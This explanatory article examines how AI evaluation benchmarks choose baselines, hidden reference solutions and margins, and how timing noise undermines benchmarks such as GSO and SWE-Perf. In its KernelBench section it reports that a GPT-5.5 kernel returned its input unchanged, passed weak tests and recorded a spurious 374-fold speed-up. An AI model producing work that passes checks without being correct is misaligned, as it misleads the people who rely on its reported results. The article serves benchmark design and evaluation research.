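# Reference Solutions and Headroom over a Baseline in AI Evaluation Tasks

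## What a baseline, a reference solution and headroom are

Designers of AI evaluations often give an AI agent (a language model that can run commands, edit files and read the results) something that already works, such as a slow program or a weakly trained model, and ask for a better one. These tasks have no right answer, so designers measure two solutions in advance to judge how much better the agent's result is. The *baseline* is the correct but unoptimised solution that the agent starts from. The *reference solution* is a much stronger one, usually made by a human expert, that the agent never sees. The measured performance levels of these two solutions are the *anchors* of the scale, with the baseline at the bottom and the reference at a high point.

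*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind and lists the anchors for each task. In one task, flash_attention, the agent has to speed up attention, the operation a language model uses to relate every position in a text to every other. The baseline takes about 750 milliseconds on AutoLab's machine and the reference 100. The best agent run, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reduced the time to about 18 milliseconds.

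### Why there is no answer key

Nobody knows the fastest possible program for flash_attention, so a solution can't be marked against a known best answer. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collects 156 computer-science problems with this property. In one of them, the solver packs polyominoes, shapes like the pieces in Tetris, into the smallest possible grid. A program can easily check that no pieces overlap and calculate what share of the grid they fill. A human expert filled 87% and OpenAI's GPT-5 filled 47%. The expert's packing is plainly better, but nobody knows whether 87% is close to the best possible.

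*FrontierSmith* (2026), a method for generating such problems in bulk, describes them as lacking a tractable certificate of optimality, meaning a proof that no better solution exists and that can be checked in reasonable time. For the contest problems in *ALE-Bench* (2025), such as delivery routing and crew scheduling, the true optima are out of reach and scores can keep rising. *InnoGym* (2025) allows that some tasks may have no optimum, so it bases its evaluation on the best solutions known so far.

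There are exceptions, such as a set of chess puzzles, which has a perfect score. Some metrics also have a best possible value, such as a success rate of 1 or a perplexity of 1, and *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) builds its scale on these values. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a test text, so lower is better. But a perplexity of 1 would require the model to predict every next word with certainty, which is impossible for ordinary prose, so it is a poor estimate of what a good researcher could reach in an afternoon.

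### What a raw result leaves open

A running time of 18 milliseconds is only a small improvement if the starting program took 20, and that same program might take 40 on another computer. Results can differ even between two machines of the same model. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), which covers the tuning of software that serves language models to users, reports a configuration that cut a task's time from 3,608 to 3,073 milliseconds on one machine, a speed-up of 1.174. On a second machine of the same hardware model, the speed-up was only 1.0049. The paper's rule is to compare only ratios, each against a baseline measured again on the same machine.

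A ratio to the baseline depends on which baseline the designer picked. In the same paper, one small routine ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive file the project began with, but 2.03 times as fast as the decent version that the search set out to improve. Ratios also aren't comparable across tasks. The 18-millisecond run was about 42 times as fast as its baseline, well beyond the flash_attention reference. In AutoLab's fft_rust task, where the agent speeds up a Fourier transform, a 42-fold gain would be a weak result because the reference is 10,000 times as fast as the baseline.

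Quality measures have the same problem. In AutoLab's scaling_law task, the agent trains a small language model from scratch. The paper's table of scoring anchors lists a baseline perplexity of 25 and a reference of 18, so a perplexity of 20 falls between them. The paper's description of the task instead gives a baseline of about 95 and a reference of about 23, and by those figures a perplexity of 20 would beat the human expert.

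### The parts of an AutoLab task

An AutoLab task has five parts: an instruction, an environment, a verifier, a reference solution and a time budget.

The instruction describes in plain language what to improve. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran AutoLab's tasks with seven models and printed one instruction in full in *Beyond Final Scores*. The agent must train a model that reads images to solve more visual maths problems. The text lists the training data, the two files the agent may edit, the single graphics processor (GPU) it can use and the eight-hour limit. It also contains a *gate*, a condition that a submission must meet to earn any score. The submission gets zero if the trained model loses more than 10% of its accuracy on general questions about images.

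The environment is a sealed-off software container that holds the baseline code and a local test script. The agent can run this script any number of times. In the visual maths task, the script runs only a quick check on 20 maths problems and 10 general ones.

The *verifier* is the hidden program that checks the finished submission and measures its performance on inputs the agent has not seen. In the visual maths task, these include 100 held-out maths problems. If the agent could see the inputs that decide its score, it could spend hours fitting its solution to them.

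The reference solution also stays hidden, since an agent that could read it would only need to copy it. Agents may still be able to see its score. For a side experiment, Xu and colleagues told agents in a prompt to note the reference score given in the task instruction, so at least some instructions seem to include it, although the visual maths instruction that Li and colleagues print does not.

The budget limits wall-clock time, from 2 hours for the smallest puzzles to 12 hours for work on whole language models. For flash_attention, it is 2 hours. The agent has to write the attention routine in C for a single processor thread and compute the result in small tiles. The text has 4,096 positions, so a full table of every position against every other would have about 16.8 million entries, and the agent may not store the whole table. Claude Opus 4.6 reached its 18 milliseconds after about 40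 minutes and 44 rounds of changing and timing the code.

AutoLab has 36 such tasks in four categories:

| Category | Tasks | An example of the agent's job |
|---|---|---|
| System optimisation | 15 | Sort 50 million numbers faster |
| Puzzle and challenge | 10 | Build a sorting network from fewer comparisons |
| Model development | 7 | Train a model to predict the next frames of a video |
| CUDA (code for Nvidia GPUs) | 4 | Decode compressed data faster on a GPU |

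The first and last rows are *systems tasks*, in which the agent makes software faster or smaller without changing what it computes. In a *model-development task*, the agent trains, tunes or serves a machine-learning model to improve a quality measure. The puzzles vary, and their metrics range from gate counts to the number of parameters in a tiny neural network.

Xu and colleagues built the benchmark to find out whether models can keep measuring and revising their work for hours. Across 17 models, they found that persistence predicted the final score better than the quality of the first attempt did. On flash_attention, xAI's Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and stopped soon after. A task can only expose differences in persistence if it leaves plenty to improve after the first attempt, which is why the distance between the anchors matters.

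Papers use these terms differently. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU code, the "reference implementation" is a readable program that defines the correct output but is not necessarily fast. The paper uses a separate baseline for timing. This reference implementation is closer to AutoLab's starting code than to its expert solution.

### Why the reference must win by a clear margin

Xu and colleagues require every reference to beat its baseline by "a non-trivial margin". The *margin* is the measured difference between the two. Runtime margins are easiest to read as ratios. For flash_attention, the ratio is 750 / 100, or 7.5, a little under the tenfold gain that they describe as typical for systems tasks. For model development, they describe a clear statistical gain.

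The stated purpose is to ensure that each task contains an improvement for an agent to find. If the starting code were already close to the best possible, a strong agent would submit much the same program as one that did nothing. *AutoTuneBench* compares experiments on tasks without headroom to coin flips, and recommends checking for headroom before making any comparison. Other designers check for it when they select tasks. *PerfCodeBench* (2026) drops any task whose reference is not faster than its baseline, one of several filters that cut more than 8,000 candidates to 1,854. For the contest-style problems in FrontierCS, Mang and colleagues have a second expert check that no known solution is so close to the optimum that little headroom remains.

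A speed-up must be large relative to the noise in the timings to count, because the same program's running time varies from run to run. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics simulations on GPUs, timed each unchanged reference program 13 or 14 times. The typical variation was 0.9% for the median task and 3.0% for the worst, so the benchmark counts a submission as faster only when it wins by more than 5%. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) shows the consequences of ignoring this noise. It reran the reference solutions from three benchmarks, GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, on different machines and found that some in each benchmark ran slower than the code they were supposed to improve. SWE-Perf had the steadiest timings of the three, so noisy machines cannot explain its failures. The other two benchmarks have much larger speed-ups, so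 similar or larger variation rarely changed the verdict there.

A clear margin between the baseline and the reference also gives each task a unit for measuring results. AutoLab's results come in seconds, perplexity, accuracy and parameter counts, which can't be averaged directly. Designers can put them on a common scale by measuring each result against its task's margin. This also preserves information that a pass mark would discard. *AI4AI-Bench* points out that whether a submission beat the baseline is a single bit. On that test, a flash_attention run of 700 milliseconds would look the same as one of 18 milliseconds.

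Scores are unreliable when the gap between the baseline and the reference is too small relative to timing noise. Suppose the flash_attention reference took 740 milliseconds instead of 100. It would then be only 10 milliseconds faster than the baseline, while a 3% variation in the baseline's timing is about 22 milliseconds. An agent that changed nothing could beat the reference by luck.

Finally, a working reference shows that the improvement is possible. When every model scores zero, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the task is very hard or impossible on that machine within those rules. Xu and colleagues therefore accept a task only if the reference reliably reaches its target within the budget on the intended hardware. However, the fact that a finished program runs in a tenth of a second does not prove that anyone could have devised it in two hours.

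### Margin, headroom and difficulty

*Headroom* is the room between the baseline and the best attainable solution. The margin is only a lower bound on it. In flash_attention, the baseline and the reference solution showed that a 7.5-fold speed-up was possible, but not that it was the limit. An agent's run then reached 18 milliseconds, by the agent's own timing, which raised the proven headroom to about 42-fold. The run also showed that the *remaining headroom*, the room between the reference and the best attainable solution, is at least 5.6-fold (100 divided by 18). We can't determine from these three times how far below 18 milliseconds a solution could go.

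Some designers try to estimate the top of the scale directly. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, gives each task a "ceiling" in place of AutoLab's reference. Six ceilings are exact answers, as with the chess puzzles, and six are calculated engineering limits. Four lie slightly beyond the best known result, eight come from a model or a reference solution, and the last two are targets the task authors set. The authors concede that some ceilings may be unreachable and that agents may exceed others, so even an explicit estimate of headroom is often an educated guess.

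A task's difficulty is only loosely related to the margin between its baseline and its reference, as AutoLab's results show. In the hash_join task, where the agent speeds up the matching of rows between two database tables, the reference is 500 times as fast as the baseline, yet all eleven models in the main comparison averaged above the score that AutoLab awards for equalling the reference. In regex_engine, a text-search task, the reference is only about four times as fast as the baseline, and only one model averaged above that score.

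A wide margin between the baseline and the reference does not necessarily mean a task is easy, though a very slow baseline may leave an obvious mistake to fix. In the ntt_butterfly_cuda task, the reference runs a transform used in cryptography about 86 times as fast as the baseline, and no model's average came near the reference level. Xu and colleagues had put both this task and hash_join in their lower difficulty tier, which is for classic optimisations with well-known techniques, so a designer's own sense of what is hard is not a reliable guide either.

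The remaining option is to measure a task's difficulty by having agents attempt it. Cole and colleagues rejected a task in its current form if a leading agent's average score over three attempts was at least two-thirds of the way from baseline to ceiling. They acknowledge that low scores on OWE-Bench are partly a result of how they chose the tasks, and are weak evidence of how agents perform at ordinary engineering. Xu and colleagues chose tasks for realism and variety and did not tune them to be hard, so a task like hash_join could be included.

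## Producing the baseline and the reference solution

A designer can widen a task's margin by giving the agent worse starting code, without finding a better reference. Xu and colleagues aim for a baseline at the level of a first working version, and many AutoLab baselines are at that level. In levenshtein_distance, where the agent counts the single-letter edits that separate two strings, the baseline uses the textbook method of filling in a table row by row. In icp_correspondence_step_cuda, which matches the points of two 3D scans, the baseline compares every point in one scan with every point in the other.

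### What a competent first attempt looks like

Often there are several textbook methods for the same job, and the choice between them can account for most of the margin between baseline and reference. In discover_sorting, the agent designs a sorting network for 16 inputs, which is a fixed sequence of comparators, steps that compare two values and swap them if they are out of order. The baseline is Ken Batcher's bitonic network, with 80 comparators, and the reference is a published network with 60. Five of the eleven models in AutoLab's main comparison had a best score of 0.85, which corresponds to 63 comparators. Batcher's other textbook design, the odd-even merge network, is the same size. Those agents may not have used it, but switching to it from the bitonic network is enough to cover 85% of the distance to the reference. If it were the baseline, the margin would be only three comparators,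 all of them hard to remove.

A designer can also weaken a model-development baseline by stopping its training early. In multilingual_ocr, the agent trains a model to read printed Persian and Bengali. The baseline trains for only 60 steps and reaches a character error rate of 0.72, compared with 0.32 for the reference. The agent has eight hours on a GPU, and few researchers with that much time would stop after 60 steps. An agent could probably close part of the gap just by training for longer.

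A realistic baseline can also come from a first attempt at the task. For *OPT-BENCH*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 20 machine-learning tasks from contests on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. An AI agent called AIDE drafted each starting script, and four PhD-level experts refined the drafts. One script cleans a table of passenger data, fits a single standard classifier and reports its accuracy. The baselines still depend on the team's judgement, because the team wanted scripts with "ample headroom" and so had a reason to stop refining early.

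A fair baseline runs to the end and passes the verifier's correctness checks. It uses a sensible textbook method, with the settings an ordinary user would switch on. It may use any libraries and numerical shortcuts the agent may use. The designer measures it on the same machine as the submissions.

### A baseline that crashes

AutoLab's flux2_klein_lora task starts from code that crashes during training because the supplied configuration file needs more memory than the GPU has. The agent has four hours and one GPU to teach an image generator, FLUX.2 klein, a new visual concept from 15 pictures by training a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to a large model whose own weights stay fixed. The verifier's quality score combines how closely the generated images resemble the concept pictures, how similar their structure is, and how well they match eight text prompts.

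That leaves two candidates for the bottom of the scale. The task's configuration lists 0.0, the score for a crash. FLUX.2 klein without any LoRA, however, already scores about 0.49, and the reference scores 0.88. AutoLab scores this task by how far a result has moved from the baseline towards the reference, so the choice of floor matters a great deal:

| Quality of the agent's result | Score from a floor of 0.0 | Score from a floor of 0.49 |
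|---|---|---|
| 0.49 (the untuned model) | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 0.88 (the reference) | 1 | 1 |

The lower floor would widen the margin from 0.39 to 0.88 without improving the reference. An agent would then earn more than half the available score for a model that had learned almost nothing.

Xu and colleagues state in a footnote that the anchor is 0.49, and they give no score to a result that fails to beat the untuned model. Their published results fit this anchor. If it were 0.0, the lowest possible positive score under the same rule would be about 0.56, but the best runs of five models scored between 0.11 and 0.41.

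A task could reasonably give the agent a broken configuration, since fixing memory errors is an ordinary part of this work. A pass/fail gate is enough to test that skill. An agent earns zero if it never gets the training to run, and it still has to improve on 0.49 once the training works.

### KernelBench and PyTorch's default speed

A baseline that runs correctly but more slowly than it would for any experienced user is harder to notice than one that crashes. The best-known example is KernelBench. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 250 programs written in PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, and asked them to write faster kernels, the small programs that do the actual computation on a GPU. Level 1 has single operations, Level 2 short chains of operations and Level 3 whole networks.

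KernelBench's measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the model's code is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline. The baseline is PyTorch's default "eager" mode, which runs each operation as it comes up. With p set to 1, any correct kernel faster than the baseline counts as a success. The benchmark supplies no expert kernels, because the team expected people to run it on many kinds of hardware, so PyTorch is the only point of comparison. In early 2025, even the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average.

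The strength of this baseline varies with the operation. For a large matrix multiplication, eager mode calls cuBLAS, a library that Nvidia has tuned heavily. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) tests a small model (7 billion parameters) against this baseline and finds that it cannot beat eager mode on operations limited by arithmetic speed. Eager mode is much easier to beat on a chain of small operations, because it launches a separate kernel for each step and writes every intermediate result to memory. A single fused kernel avoids both. *SOL-ExecBench* also criticizes the baseline because a solution can beat PyTorch here without using any of the latest hardware features.

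Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that one setting made KernelBench's baseline artificially slow. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a mode called TF32, which rounds numbers slightly so that fast matrix units can multiply them. One line of code turns it on in PyTorch, but the baseline leaves it off. The team estimates that turning it on makes the baseline more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the problems. On Level 2, this change alone cut the average speed-up of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 1.67 to 0.88, so kernels that had seemed much faster than PyTorch were slower on average.

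Across all three levels, GPT-5.5 fell from 1.43 to 0.88, partly because the team also tightened the correctness tests. One GPT-5.5 kernel was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero but returned its input unchanged. It passed the old tests because they contained no negative numbers, and it recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

It is debatable whether TF32 belongs in the baseline, since it rounds numbers that the program specifies in full precision. But if a submission may round its numbers and still pass, the baseline should be allowed to round too. Zhang and colleagues concede that their change penalises models that sensibly use cuBLAS. They also repeated the test in BF16, a lower-precision format in which PyTorch uses the fast matrix units by default. In that test, GPT-5.5's Level 2 kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed, so models can beat a well-configured baseline on some work.

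Other researchers have compared kernels with torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. In *KernelOPT* (2026), code compiled with torch.compile alone ran 1.22, 1.56 and 1.43 times as fast as eager mode on the three levels. An agent with an average speed-up of 1.5 over eager mode on Level 2 would therefore do slightly worse than torch.compile, which any PyTorch user already has. According to *Dr. Kernel* (2026), trivial changes that slightly outperform eager mode typically fail to beat the compiled program.

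Compiled code is sometimes easier to beat than eager mode. In the original results of Ouyang and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 beat eager mode on 12% of Level 1 tasks and compiled code on 38%, because compiled code has an overhead that matters when the kernel is tiny. The compiler also fails on some programs, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues kept eager mode. A designer can time both and use the faster one for each task.

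*Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses three baselines: eager mode, PyTorch's compiler at its most thorough setting, and TensorRT, another optimising compiler. In one comparison, *KernelFoundry* (2026) times its generated kernels directly against the oneDNN library, without PyTorch, whose overhead can slow the baseline. The kernels were faster than the library on three of five operations but reached only 0.35 times its speed on a matrix multiplication.

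All of these baselines also change over time. *SOL-ExecBench* objects to "mutable" software baselines because a new release of PyTorch can erase a kernel's speed-up even though the kernel has not changed. A speed-up over PyTorch therefore means little without the version number and settings.

### Where reference solutions come from

The questions about the reference solution are different, and mostly concern who made it and under what conditions. AutoLab's contributors supplied their own reference solutions. GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency use expert-written patches that open-source projects merged. OPT-BENCH uses winning Kaggle solutions for its machine-learning tasks and standard algorithms for another ten problems. Before OPT-BENCH, OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) compared agents' scores with those that earned medals on Kaggle.

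| Source | Effort behind it | Did its author work under the agent's limits? | Could it be in training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task contributor | Expert work, hours unpublished for AutoLab | Unknown for AutoLab | The hidden code is unlikely to be at first; the method often is |
| Merged patch | Part of a project's normal development | No | Very likely, if it predates the model |
| Competition winner | Often weeks or months | No | Likely, if the winner published it |
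| Standard algorithm | Little, once the method is known | No | The method, yes; the answers to new problems, no |

A contributor's own solution takes the designer the most effort to obtain, because an expert has to solve the task before anyone can use it. At least two other experts then review each AutoLab task. The advantage is that the reference fits the task's exact rules and hardware. Xu and colleagues asked senior researchers and engineers for problems from their own work, so a reference may draw on months of earlier experience. The paper does not report how long any reference took to write or whether the contributors kept to the agents' time budgets.

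Hiding the reference code also doesn't hide the idea behind it. The levenshtein_distance reference uses a published algorithm by Gene Myers that processes many table cells at once, and the paper's task description names the algorithm. AutoLab is open source, so later models may have learned during training how to solve its tasks.

Merged patches take little work to use as reference solutions because experts have already written them, although the designer still has to find them and make them run. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two collections of such patches. The median expert patch in GSO changes 140 lines and makes the code 2.43 times as fast. In SWE-fficiency-Lite, a 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency, it changes only 20 lines and makes the code 3.57 times as fast. The number of lines changed is therefore a poor guide to the size of the gain, and it is also a poor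 guide to how long the expert spent finding the slow part. Maintainers have to read and support what they merge, so a merged patch may not be the fastest one its author could have written.

The agent's tools also affect this comparison. With a general-purpose agent program, GPT-5.1 matched the expert on 19.6% of GSO tasks. Deng and colleagues then gave it summaries from a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time. They also ran the relevant tests after each attempt and had the model look for further gains. With these changes, it matched the expert on 39.2% of the tasks, using the same references. Experts can use profilers too, so the lower figure partly reflects the tools the agent had. The projects include NumPy and pandas, whose code is public, so a model may have seen the patch it has to match.

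Competition winners set a higher bar than a single expert because they are the best of a large field. Li, Chen and colleagues treat the gold-medal solution as the upper bound for each Kaggle task. Their agents had four processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and at most 20 steps, whereas Kaggle contests often last weeks or months and many let entrants use their own hardware. The best model covered 0.65 of the distance from the starting script to the winning solution, and the remaining 0.35 reflects differences in time and equipment as well as skill. A medal threshold, as in MLE-bench, is more limited because it is only a leaderboard score, which a designer can't rerun on the agent's machine or under the agent's time limit.

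OPT-BENCH's other ten tasks are classic problems, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, for which no fast method of finding the best answer is known. Their reference solutions come from algorithms such as simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a solution and accepts changes that make it worse less and less often as it runs. Such a program is quick to write and can produce references for any number of new problems.

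Li, Chen and colleagues call these algorithms a proxy for human expert reasoning, but the comparison is uneven. The agent isn't allowed to write a program for these tasks and has to write out the route itself, while simulated annealing can test thousands of routes by computer. The best model covered 0.79 of the distance to the reference. The remaining gap is between a model reasoning without code and a search program, so it is weak evidence of how a person would do under the same restriction.

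### What to publish with the score

The same score can support very different conclusions, depending on how the reference was produced. On flash_attention, ten of the eleven models in AutoLab's main comparison beat the reference in at least one of three runs. The agents had a two-hour budget, so this would be a modest achievement if the contributor wrote the reference in an hour, but a remarkable one if the contributor spent two weeks on it.

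Sometimes it is unclear which solution is the reference. In AutoLab's resnet_bit_flip task, the agent must ruin a small image classifier by changing as few bits of its weights as possible. As with scaling_law, the paper gives two references. The task description lists 40 changes, based on a method published in 2025, while the table of scoring anchors lists 1. The best run by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.99, which corresponds to two changes on the table's scale. That is one-twentieth of the first reference but one more than the second. To judge whether the agent beat a human expert, a reader needs to know who, if anyone, produced the one-change solution.

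Designers should publish a short record for each task. For the reference, it should give the source, the hours spent, the hardware and tools used, and any earlier work it builds on. For the baseline, it should give the software versions, the settings, and the verifier's score for the untouched starting point. Contributors can note most of this as they work, and hours in particular are very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

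The record should also give the date the reference or its method became public. Readers can compare that date with a model's training cutoff and look separately at the tasks whose solutions could not have been in the training data. For merged patches, the project's history already contains the date.

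## Setting the margin for systems tasks

After timing a baseline and a reference solution, a designer has to decide whether the gap between them is wide enough to keep the task. Four benchmarks of program speed have rules for this, which differ widely. In AutoLab, the reference for a systems task should be about ten times as fast as the baseline, while in SWE-Perf it is enough for an expert to save a little over 5% of the running time.

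The difference is largely due to where the references come from. AutoLab's contributors built their own tasks, so they could choose a slower starting point or a larger problem. The other three benchmarks use merged patches, so their designers could only choose which patches to keep. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has 102 tasks from ten codebases, *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 140 from nine, and *SWE-fficiency* (2025), the largest of the three, has 498. The GSO and SWE-fficiency thresholds below come from *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, a July 2026 audit of all three benchmarks.

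| Benchmark | What the reference must achieve | Smallest saving that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| AutoLab | "Typically" ten times the baseline's speed | No strict minimum |
| GSO | 1.2 times the baseline's speed on each selected test (1.1 as a fallback for tasks with few tests) | 17% of the runtime (9% for the fallback) |
| SWE-Perf | A statistically supported saving on each selected test | Just over 5% |
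| SWE-fficiency | A mean saving of more than twice the standard deviation of the patched program's runtime | Depends on the noise |

### AutoLab's tenfold rule and its own tasks

Xu and colleagues publish the baseline and reference runtimes for their 15 system-optimisation tasks and four CUDA tasks. Dividing one by the other gives these margins:

| Margin | System optimisation | CUDA |
|---|---|---|
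| Below 5 | sstable_compaction_rs (2.4), regex_engine (4.1) | |
| 5 to 10 | levenshtein_distance (6.7), flash_attention (7.5), concurrent_kv_wal (8.6), agent_tool_routing (9.6) | msm_pippenger (9.0) |
| 10 to 100 | radix_sort (13), sha256_throughput (17), aes128_ctr (30), gaussian_blur (48), bm25_search_go (70) | huffman_canonical_decode (18), ntt_butterfly (86) |
| 100 or more | z_order_range_scan (100), bvh_raytracer (127), hash_join (500), fft_rust (10,000) | icp_correspondence_step (231) |

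Nine of the 15 system-optimisation tasks have a margin of at least tenfold, and the median margin is about 17-fold. "Typically" is therefore a fair description, but six tasks fall short of tenfold, two of them by a lot.

The task with the narrowest margin is sstable_compaction_rs, in which the agent speeds up a program that merges sorted data files, as many databases do in the background. The reference cuts the time from 99 milliseconds to 41. Any correct program has to read and write all the records, which probably limits how much time even an expert can save.

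At the other end, fft_rust goes from 10 seconds to 1 millisecond. The task transforms a signal of 32,768 values. Computing the Fourier transform directly from its definition takes about 32,768 squared, or 1.07 billion, multiplications. The fast Fourier transform, a standard textbook algorithm, takes on the order of 32,768 × 15, or about 490,000. If the baseline uses the direct method, which would explain its ten seconds, switching algorithms accounts for a factor of about 2,200, and the remaining factor of four or five would come from careful engineering.

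When the baseline and the reference use different algorithms, the margin also depends on the size of the input. In icp_correspondence_step_cuda, the baseline compares each of 200,000 points with each of 500,000 others, while the reference searches a tree. Doubling both sets of points would quadruple the baseline's comparisons and slightly more than double the reference's steps. If the runtimes followed these counts, the margin would rise from 231 to about 440. A designer can reach almost any fixed ratio by changing the input size, so the ratio means little unless that size is realistic.

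A wide margin doesn't guarantee precise timing either. The table of anchors lists the fft_rust reference as 0.001 seconds, which could be rounded from anything between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, so the true margin could be anywhere between about 6,700 and 20,000. This hardly matters for telling the reference from the baseline, but it matters a great deal for an agent that finishes in 0.8 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues separately require that repeated runs of the reference vary too little to explain differences in score, but they state this as a principle, without a number.

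### GSO's threshold for each test

Shetty and colleagues use a language model to search the history of popular open-source projects for changes that seem to be optimisations. The model then writes tests that run a realistic workload. One test for NumPy, for example, takes a book from Project Gutenberg, adds 1,000 random strings and times a series of text replacements. The team runs each test before and after the developer's change, keeps the changes that bring a significant gain on several tests, and then reviews them by hand.

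The minimum speed-up of 1.2 applies to each test separately. A minimum average speed-up would be easier to meet, but it could be met even if the expert's change did nothing on one of the tests.

The manual review also removes some tasks that have a good margin between baseline and expert. In a few candidates, a model could match the expert with a one-line change that cached a function's results, which means storing them and reusing them when the function is called again with the same input.

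### How SWE-Perf calculates a minimum gain

He et al. used each project's existing unit tests, which developers write to check that the code is correct. They began with 102,241 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project. In a first screening, they ran the tests three times on the code before and after each change and looked for tests whose average runtime fell by more than 30%. This left 1,696 candidates.

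The final check is more careful. After a short warm-up, the team runs each test 20 times on the original code and 20 times on the expert's version. They discard outliers, meaning runs that lie too far outside the middle half of the measurements. The allowance on either side equals the width of that middle half. (The paper prints the upper limit with a minus sign where it needs a plus. Taken literally, this would discard the slowest three-quarters of the runs, so it is presumably a misprint.)

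The next step is to find the largest gain that the measurements clearly support. The procedure reduces all the original code's runtimes by some percentage and checks whether the expert's version is still significantly faster. The reduction starts at zero and rises one percentage point at a time until the difference is no longer significant. The last reduction at which the expert's version was still significantly faster is the minimum gain, written δ.

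The check at each step is a Mann–Whitney U test, which uses only the order of the runtimes. It compares every run of one program with every run of the other and counts how often the first is slower. The count gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two programs were equally fast. He and colleagues call the difference significant when p is below 0.1.

Suppose the original code takes 101, 102, 103, 104 and 105 milliseconds in five runs, and the expert's version takes 91, 92, 93, 94 and 95. Comparing each original run with each expert run gives 25 pairs.

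| Advantage given to the original | Pairs in which the original is still slower | p |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 of 25 | 0.004 |
| 6% | 24 of 25 | 0.008 |
| 7% | 22 of 25 | 0.028 |
| 8% | 19 of 25 | 0.111 |

The difference is no longer significant at 8%, so δ is 7%. This is a cautious estimate, because the mean runtime fell by 9.7%, from 103 to 93 milliseconds. SWE-Perf keeps a test if δ is above 5%, so it would keep this one.

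The fixed floor of 5% matters because a significance test can detect a very small difference with enough repetitions. Without the floor, a saving of 0.5% could become the basis for a task.

Only 140 of the 1,696 candidates survived the final check, and the experts' average gain on them was 10.85%, far below the 30% that every selected test had shown in the first screening. Part of the drop comes from using a cautious measure. The final check also used five processor cores instead of one. Chance must have contributed too. One project, xarray, averages more than 220,000 test cases per version, and with that many tests and three runs each, some will look 30% faster by luck.

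### SWE-fficiency's rule with invented timings

SWE-fficiency's rule is simpler. The baseline's mean runtime must exceed the expert version's by more than twice the standard deviation of the expert version's runtimes.

Suppose the baseline averages 1,000 milliseconds and five runs of the expert's version take 930, 940, 950, 960 and 970 milliseconds. The mean saving is 50 milliseconds. The standard deviation of the five runs is 15.8 milliseconds, and the saving exceeds twice that, 31.6 milliseconds, so the task qualifies. If the runs instead take 910, 930, 950, 970 and 990 milliseconds, the mean saving is still 50 milliseconds, but twice the standard deviation is 63.2 milliseconds, so the task does not qualify.

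The rule sets no minimum saving. If the patched program's standard deviation were 2 milliseconds, a saving of 5 milliseconds in a second would be enough. The rule also doesn't account for noise in the baseline. If baseline runs ranged from 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, the rule would use only their mean, and a handful of runs would give a poor estimate of it.

Larger speed-ups pass easily. If the expert's version took 100 milliseconds, its standard deviation would have to reach 450 before the task failed.

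### Replaying 740 expert patches

All three rules use timings that the designers took when they built the benchmarks. The July 2026 audit tested whether the expert patches would still qualify on other machines. Its team reran all 740 patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, two with Intel processors and two with AMD, from generations released between 2019 and 2025. Each machine had 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory, as did the machines that GSO and SWE-fficiency originally used. The team replayed each patch three times on each type, for twelve replays in all, and applied the patch's own benchmark rule to each replay.

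| Expert patches that... | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| are in the benchmark | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| produced a usable result in every replay | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| ran faster than the baseline in every replay | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| met the benchmark's own rule in every replay | 39 | 11 | 411 |

By this standard, 38% of GSO's tasks, 8% of SWE-Perf's and 83% of SWE-fficiency's still qualify. Few tasks failed because a program wouldn't run. Two SWE-Perf tasks lacked software they needed, and one of the four GSO failures involved processor instructions that did not carry over to another chip. AutoLab's aes128_ctr task could have the same problem, since its main challenge is using a chip's built-in encryption instructions.

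GSO drops from 91 to 39 even though most of its expert patches are clearly faster than the baseline everywhere. A likely reason is that every selected test must reach its threshold in every replay. If a task has ten tests, each with an independent 99% chance of reaching the threshold in any one replay, the chance that all ten do so in twelve straight replays is 0.99^120, or about 30%. SWE-fficiency times a single script per task, so its patches have far fewer chances to fail.

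The auditors accept that requiring success in all twelve replays may exclude usable tasks. A patch that qualified eleven times counts the same as one that never qualified. The figure of 39 is therefore better evidence that some of GSO's tests are weak than that most of its tasks are useless.

### Why SWE-Perf's margins disappeared

SWE-Perf's failures are more serious, and the audit's strictness explains only part of them. Fewer than half of its expert patches beat the baseline by any amount in every replay. Its timings were steady, so the gains must have been too small.

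For each task, the auditors compared the change in runtime from the expert's patch with the standard deviation of that change over the twelve replays. The median GSO patch cut the runtime by 54.20%, with a standard deviation of 3.81 percentage points, or 0.07 times the gain. The median SWE-fficiency patch cut it by 56.04%, with a standard deviation of 2.41 points, or 0.04 times the gain. The median SWE-Perf patch cut it by only 0.03%, with a standard deviation of 1.41 points, or 43.23 times the gain.

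The figure of 43.23 somewhat exaggerates the contrast. It comes from dividing by a number close to zero, so a slightly different median would have changed it a lot. The SWE-Perf gains are also measured with the benchmark's own conservative score, while the other two are plain speed-ups. A more reliable figure is that 101 of the 138 usable SWE-Perf tasks had a median change within five percentage points of zero. Most of these patches are unlikely to meet a 5% threshold on any machine.

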